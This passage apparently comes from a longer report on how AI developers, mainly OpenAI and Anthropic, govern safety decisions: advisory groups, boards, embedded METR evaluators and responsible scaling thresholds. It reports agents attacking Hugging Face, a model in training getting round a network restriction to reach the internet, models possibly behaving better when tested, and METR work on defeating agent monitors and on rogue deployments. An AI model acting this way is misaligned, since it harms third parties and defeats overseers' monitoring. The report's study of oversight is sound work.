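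Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and wants to sell access to it. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing, perhaps by outside experts. If it has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each protection works, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other terms, such as selling only to vetted customers.

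The recommendation goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee, who makes the final decision, accepts the remaining risk, and may also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by failing to give advice.

The advisory group has some formal authority. It approves the accounts of how each capability could lead to disaster, decides whether the framework covers unclear cases, and judges which threshold a model has reached. The threshold judgement matters because OpenAI's published rules set requirements for each threshold. An executive who released a model at the High threshold without safeguards would be breaking the company's own rules, which is harder to defend than disagreeing with an adviser. But the rules only require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the group can only make a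 recommendation about whether safeguards meet that standard.

The group's independence is limited. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and sets the budget and staffing for work under the framework. The members are leaders from different parts of the company, so most presumably have other jobs there. A member who objected to an important launch might not be reappointed, and might have to explain the objection to colleagues who had spent months preparing the launch.

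OpenAI's framework imposes no duty to respond like the one on British nuclear operators. The company promises to document the advisory group's reasoning, but does not require an executive who rejects the advice to answer it in writing. It partly makes up for this by promising to publish its reasoning for major launches and by letting employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. An executive who overruled the group would therefore have to expect that many of the company's engineers might find out.

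The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a capability protects few people if it is available elsewhere. But it makes the safety standard depend partly on what rivals do, so an adviser who opposes a launch may have to argue about a rival's model as well as OpenAI's.

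### The board's power to reverse a decision

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent organisation. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of its four initial members, so he was helping to oversee decisions he was responsible for as chief executive.

The committee has since gained some outside backing. Its chair is now Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2025 California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new corporate structure, in which it could raise capital more easily. This would make it harder for OpenAI to ignore or abolish the committee.

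Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Some accounts describe a stronger power. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, an article based on TechCrunch's reporting, states that the committee has the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. The difference matters most when the directors are busy or undecided. If each release needed their approval, it would wait until they acted, but under the published procedure it goes ahead unless they intervene.

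A board that reverses a launch may disappoint customers and investors, so it will probably let smaller mistakes pass, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Reversing a decision is also slow compared with how fast AI systems work. A board could stop a planned release, but an AI model that misbehaves during training may do its damage in hours.

The directors also have a broad remit, which Kolter told the Associated Press runs from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. People with this much to cover usually depend on staff to tell them which decisions deserve attention. OpenAI strengthened the committee's expertise in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who had led the company's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says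 firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. He should therefore hear about business plans early.

Christiano is unlikely to be a passive member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge that way. Two days after the statement, Сизов reported that Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's safety incidents.

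OpenAI's history also shows that a board's formal authority may give it little actual power. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, but he returned after 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the directors suspected that he had misled them, so the dispute was about trust rather than a particular launch. Even so, a director considering reversing one of Altman's decisions will probably remember what happened.

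### Earlier safety teams

The researchers who test models and develop safeguards work below the advisory group and the committee, and OpenAI has often reorganised them. Its Superalignment team studied how people might supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in 2024, complaining that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into the company's research.

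Leike's complaint resembles the shuttle safety offices' problem, except that the shortage was of computing power instead of money. AI safety researchers need computing power to run large experiments, so a team that has a secure reporting line but too little computing power may be unable to check a claim about the newest model.

A few months later, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which worked on preparations for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work). It has also disbanded Mission Alignment, a team created in September 2024, and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The closed teams did different work, though people often list the closures together as evidence that OpenAI is abandoning safety. The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission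 alignment team* reported that OpenAI described Mission Alignment as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. If that is accurate, closing it removed little oversight. The loss of Superalignment was more serious, though that team mainly did research and did not approve launches.

### Safety under a vice president of research

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

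The argument for the merger is that it lets safety staff influence a model earlier. Many of a model's behaviors come from its training, and a reviewer who first sees the finished product may be able to recommend little more than filters or restrictions on its use. A safety researcher on the training team can object to how the team rewards the model and suggest a different method. Glaese can also order research teams to make changes that an outside adviser could only request.

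Critics object that safety staff lose a separate reporting line. A researcher may think a training run is dangerous, but the person who decides their promotion now answers to an executive who also wants the run to succeed. Glaese can settle many disagreements between safety and research before anyone above her hears of them.

In the invented example used earlier, an independent adviser prevented 2.9 harms out of ten. An embedded team that spots 80% of problems, and persuades managers 90% of the time when it speaks, prevents more as long as it reports at least 40% of the problems it sees. If it reports only 30%, it prevents about 2.2. On these rough assumptions, the merger could easily improve safety, but only if researchers remain willing to tell their managers things they don't want to hear.

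Wired reported the merger on 10 July. The next day, AI agents that OpenAI was testing (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) began attacking the AI company Hugging Face. The merger therefore could not have been a response to the attack, and it was too recent to be a plausible cause.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, gave a dedicated Preparedness team the technical work behind the advisory group's decisions. The team was to research, evaluate, monitor and forecast catastrophic risks, and to combine the evidence in regular reports to the group.

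The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, summarised the newspaper as saying that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denied the report, which the Financial Times did not withdraw. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

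The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, since neither disputes that OpenAI has divided responsibility by subject. They may partly be arguing over whether several specialists who report to the same head of safety still form a team. For the advisory group, who combines the specialists' findings matters more. A model may be slightly below the danger level in cybersecurity and slightly better than expected at working unsupervised, and the combination might be more dangerous than either specialist realises. Jain could combine the findings herself or appoint someone to do it. But she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and at BP, warnings about individual refineries disappeared when staff merged them into summaries for executives.

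OpenAI seems to have had a separate leader for this work until shortly before the change. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company meets Californian and European law, lists both the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems among the people who may propose changes. When OpenAI responded to the Financial Times, it named only the head of safety.

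### Who stopped the training

OpenAI made several decisions in the second half of 2026 that cost it time and money. It announced the first on 7 August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An upcoming model, Astra, had performed so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

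On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes these steps to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. In September a model in training got around a network restriction and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

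| Decision | What prompted it | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in Astra work below the new security standard | Strong results in cybersecurity tests | Until each piece of work meets the standard |
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
| Halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
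| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in internal tests | Open-ended |

These decisions are evidence that a company without a safety veto will sometimes stop work. The disruption seems to have been real. OpenAI said the security work had significantly delayed its research, and a significant number of projects were still waiting in mid-August. Glaese told reporters that teams would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

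They are much weaker evidence that the advisory group works. OpenAI has presented them as company decisions, and it is not publicly clear whether the group recommended any of them, whether Altman, Glaese or someone else gave the order, or whether the board committee intervened. The group may have asked for a longer pause and lost the argument, or executives may have acted before it met. The framework includes a fast track for urgent risks, in which the group's chair coordinates with senior management, but OpenAI has not made clear whether it used this in July or September.

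The group's formal role is also clearer for launches than for training. The framework requires the group to review each covered release, including some powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff will use. OpenAI can choose to apply the framework to a model earlier, during development, if it expects severe risks. The Hugging Face attack came from agents in a test, before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. If "may" means that managers choose which decisions to send, the group could miss the most important ones.

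The August and September pauses also followed embarrassing incidents, and Woods warned that this kind of attention to safety fades. GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because OpenAI apparently acted on test results before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. But it did so within weeks of the other incidents, while politicians and journalists were watching closely. OpenAI would face a harder test if a profitable model had similar results after a year with no such incidents and little outside attention.

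OpenAI could make such decisions much easier to evaluate by publishing, perhaps six months later, what the group recommended, what the executive decided and why. It already promises to document the group's reasoning, so the extra work would mainly be recording the executive's answer and removing details useful to attackers.

### A rule that stops work by default

OpenAI has meanwhile given some staff more direct power to stop dangerous activity. Automated monitors examine what models do in training and in tests where they use tools, for example to run code. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a concern. If the concern looks like a serious security violation, the alert goes to safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

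Unlike Columbia's engineers, OpenAI's staff do not have to show that the model is dangerous before an activity is stopped. It stops if they cannot work out what is happening. JPMorgan's risk limits had the opposite default. OpenAI has also built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so most of the delay comes from people deciding what an alert means. If each of the two steps takes the full 30 minutes, an agent can continue for about an hour after a monitor first flags it.

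The rule will also stop some harmless work. Suppose monitors raise 200 serious alerts a month, only two of them real, and staff can clear 95% of the false ones in time. OpenAI would pause about ten harmless activities for every two dangerous ones. That is probably worthwhile when a real alert could mean another attack, but researchers who lose a day's work may press their colleagues to clear alerts faster. Staff who see 99 false alarms for each real one may also start to expect the next alert to be false. OpenAI could test for this by inserting staged violations and counting how many staff wrongly clear.

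### Releasing a Critical model

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document by August. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that at the end of September the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices, and that it called safety cases an "aspirational north star".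 Without a published Critical standard, outsiders cannot compare the model's protections with what the advisory group was supposed to require, though OpenAI may well have settled on adequate safeguards internally.

The limited release may nonetheless have been a reasonable decision. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated highly severe, and Mozilla has begun to fix them. If a reviewer with a veto had blocked the model entirely, those flaws might have remained for attackers to find. The advisory group can recommend compromises such as vetting customers, but it is not publicly known whether it suggested this one.

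### Three dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead the company's safety case programme.

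A week later they published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Frontier Governance Framework gives the council a part in safety decisions, and its role is unclear from public information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor what advanced models do, and set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

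Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. He was told only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case concerned an e-mail account for recruiting that an executive had given her access to. The three wrote that she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

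OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the researchers that monitoring and outside assessors are important, but declined to give details of the individual cases.

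The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has an interest in denying retaliation, and the researchers have an interest in denying misconduct. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Someone who had to share sensitive information with METR under changing rules could have broken one in good faith, and a manager who found that person troublesome could have enforced it more strictly than usual. The written policies in force at the time and the messages in question would be much better evidence than either side's description of them.

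In a similar episode in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, one of them a member of the Superalignment team, over alleged leaks. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Two episodes do not establish that OpenAI singles out safety staff, since it may dismiss people in other departments for leaks without anyone reporting it.

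The dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI was justified. Employees cannot see the evidence, so they have to guess which conversations are safe, and cautious employees may have fewer of them. Employees seemed willing to speak up before the dismissals, since 394 of them had signed a petition about the pace of AI development. An anonymous survey like Boeing's, which covered both pressure and fear of the consequences, would show whether that had changed, especially if OpenAI had asked the same questions a year earlier.

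The board committee is better placed than the advisory group to hear a complaint of this kind, because Altman or his designee appoints the group's members. The committee could ask an outside lawyer to examine the investigation and publish only the conclusion. That would protect confidential details and give employees an answer from someone who does not report to the managers involved.

### Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research

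During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* noted that METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to employees', after OpenAI's rival Anthropic had made a similar commitment. When OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October, it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It later ran a pilot that placed METR and Redwood Research staff inside the company.

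The arrangement resembles the Aerospace Corporation's with the Air Force. The evaluators can work beside OpenAI's researchers, but OpenAI does not decide their promotions. They can advise but have no obvious power to stop a launch. If OpenAI required a letter from them before each launch, like the one Aerospace sends, executives would find it much harder to avoid hearing their objections.

Even with permission to read a company's records, evaluators who are new to it need an employee to explain which of thousands of training runs went wrong and which log to open. If OpenAI's staff believe that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they may answer the evaluators' questions but volunteer nothing else. OpenAI could reduce this risk by writing down what employees may share and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

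OpenAI also controls whether the pilot continues. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a critical report has a reason to soften it, much as a safety engineer might soften a warning to a boss. The contracts could weaken that incentive by setting a fixed term and letting evaluators publish their conclusions, except for security-sensitive details, without OpenAI's approval. METR's reputation may also offer some protection, because journalists and legislators would probably ask why if OpenAI ended the arrangement soon after an unfavourable report.

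## Anthropic: a responsible scaling officer and outside evaluators working inside the company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its responsible scaling officer more formal power over safety than OpenAI gives its whole advisory group. The officer approves decisions about dangerous models together with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Six evaluators from METR have also worked inside the company since October 2026. They can publish their findings about its risks without Anthropic's permission, but they cannot stop the company from training or releasing a model.

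### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that it thinks could be significantly more dangerous. It has to describe the harm the models could do and the safeguards against it, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July.

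Anthropic's specialists assess the models and write a draft report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. Amodei and the responsible scaling officer receive the draft and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the models' development and release. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees that Anthropic created to hold it to its mission.

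The policy does not require the two executives to answer the criticism, but directors and trustees can compare it with the decision. They normally hear about the decision only after the executives have made it. The exception is when Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but wants to go ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, which in effect gives each a veto. Commercial pressure is probably strong in such cases. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the executives see the report first.

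The responsible scaling officer also approves individual decisions about developing and deploying models, checks major contracts against the policy, and monitors whether the work has enough resources. The officer can presumably refuse to approve a release, but the policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between the officer and Amodei, and it gives the officer no separate budget or reporting line. According to AI Productivity, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan took the post after the policy's first year, when he was also chief science officer. A research leader may want the model to succeed, a conflict of interest that OpenAI also created when it put safety and research under one vice president.

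Employees have some ways to spot and report problems without relying on the officer. At least 200 of them see each report in full, and most others see a version with few redactions, so many people could notice if the public version was misleading. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer. They can send complaints about the officer to a board member.

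Anthropic asks for criticism of its reports, but the policy does not give a standing team the job of finding flaws in them. The company has red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and wants them to become better at bypassing its models' safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. But a safety case can fail even if the safeguards work, for instance if a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual.

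Another part of Anthropic's safety case is the claim that the company would notice if its AI agents misbehaved. A METR employee tested this claim by spending three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor those agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*, which dates the results to March 2026. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise.

### The dropped pledge to pause

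Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the company some leeway if it could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, as long as it reduced the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, replaced the promise with narrower ones.

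The new promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Twice as fast means two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year's improvements in hardware and algorithms have the same effect as using nine times as much computing power, a year at double speed would have the effect of using 81 times as much (nine times nine).

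If no rival is close to building such a model, Anthropic will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every rival with a comparable model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind, but it can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in an April revision.

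Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a reasonable objection to an unconditional promise, and the old promise would have protected few people if Anthropic was going to abandon it under pressure. But the change weakens the responsible scaling officer. A Navy official can refuse to certify a submarine because a test record is missing, and under the old policy the officer could similarly have pointed to a missing safeguard. Now the officer may have to win an argument about how close a rival is and how careful it has been.

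Version 3.0 also introduced the risk reports, so Anthropic now tells outsiders more about its reasoning, though it binds itself less. Since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

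### METR's early reviews

METR began reviewing Anthropic's work before these rules existed. It published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025, after Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts.

A later review was unfavourable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But METR published its criticism in May, about three months after the model came into use, so the review could improve the argument but could not affect the release.

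### The pilot at four developers

METR also ran a pilot risk assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's raw written reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored AI.

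METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* organised the evidence by means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

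The companies had no right of approval over the joint report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact or anonymise its private information, and METR noted this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved some of its private information for publication, it could also withdraw without METR disclosing the withdrawal. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

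METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, though leaving out poorly supported claims is often good practice. METR stood by its conclusions.

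### The October agreement

Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

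The agreement that Anthropic announced on 15 October was closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' neural networks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

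Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. METR has also promised to describe the limits of its access in its report (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power or training can be commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity could justify broad redactions, since a model's training largely determines how it behaves, but METR's right to dispute them gives Anthropic a reason to keep them narrow.

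METR's access belongs to the third of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, which CNA describes as follows.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

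SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Starting a new evaluator on a small task is sensible, because Anthropic has to trust it with secrets. But an evaluator hoping to move to a higher tier has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

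The METR team is embedded at Anthropic and can read internal records and talk to researchers, but its members work for METR, which decides their pay and judges their work. The Aerospace Corporation's engineers had a similar position in Air Force programmes, but the Air Force paid for their work. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. It has other funding and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

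The team cannot veto a release. If its members thought a model was too dangerous, they could warn Anthropic and then the public, but Amodei and the responsible scaling officer would still decide whether to release it. The prospect of a critical report might change their minds, especially while Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public, but only if the evaluators finish before the release. METR tests some models before release, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

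### Objections and replies

Some security specialists doubt that such a small team can do the job. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades.

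A rough calculation supports him. Suppose Anthropic carries out 200 important training runs and tests in a month, three of which have a serious hidden problem, and the six evaluators have time to examine 12. If they choose at random, they have about a 17% chance of picking at least one of the three. In practice they should do much better, because they can concentrate on the riskiest work and employees can tell them where to look. Krell would still rather have the six evaluators than none. More examiners would not guarantee success either, since JPMorgan's federal regulator failed to uncover the London Whale trades in time.

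Another objection is that Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, so it could pick lenient ones. The rule that the Trust must approve outside reviewers is a partial safeguard, but it was written for risk reports and may not cover an embedded team. METR's criticism in May is better evidence that Anthropic did not choose it for leniency, since the company invited METR back knowing it might be critical.

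The problem is more serious with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small evaluator could, but the people running Faculty would presumably not want to lose a partnership of that size.

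The exclusion of architecture is harder to assess. Evaluators can learn a great deal by testing a model without knowing its design, and the design would be valuable to a rival. But architecture may affect whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it reached its answer, which matters for detecting deception. If a design change made this reasoning less informative, the evaluators might notice only that their tests had become harder to interpret.

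### The November findings

METR published its most detailed study of Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the company announced the agreement, but the embedded team did not produce it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the study had begun well before the agreement and was separate from it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes nothing identified as the embedded team's work.

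The researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but were very unsure of this number.

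Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the acceleration could help other developers speed up too. That is a real danger if rapid progress is itself the risk. However, Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) had already argued that AI safety lacks settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, so outsiders need the evidence as well as the evaluators' judgement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's study, so these redactions do not test the narrower rules in the October agreement.

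The result matters because a doubling is one of the ways to cross the threshold in Anthropic's own policy. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, given to METR, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought that figure more likely too high than too low, and added that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Both statements may have been honest, but someone who read only the public one would have thought the threshold was further away.

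The evaluators who saw the private version agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a post that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

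Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed this threshold. Amodei and the responsible scaling officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The latest revision, in July, clarified that AI assistance does not count toward the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and leaves the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic explains that the threshold should identify the start of rapid self-improvement. This is reasonable, but the people making such a change also have an interest in where the threshold falls.

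Crossing the threshold would make outside review compulsory for heavily redacted reports, which would change little while METR is already reviewing them. If Anthropic also had a clear lead over its rivals, its promise to delay development could be a much greater burden. METR's benchmark data put the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the pace of progress has doubled. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its policy. When estimates are this close to the threshold, Anthropic could let the Trust decide whether it has been crossed, after hearing from METR.

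## Microsoft, Google and Meta: central councils and safety staff in product groups

Microsoft, Google and Meta put AI into far more products than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a central team cannot follow all the work closely. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). All three companies have moved safety staff in recent years while keeping some central review.

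### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

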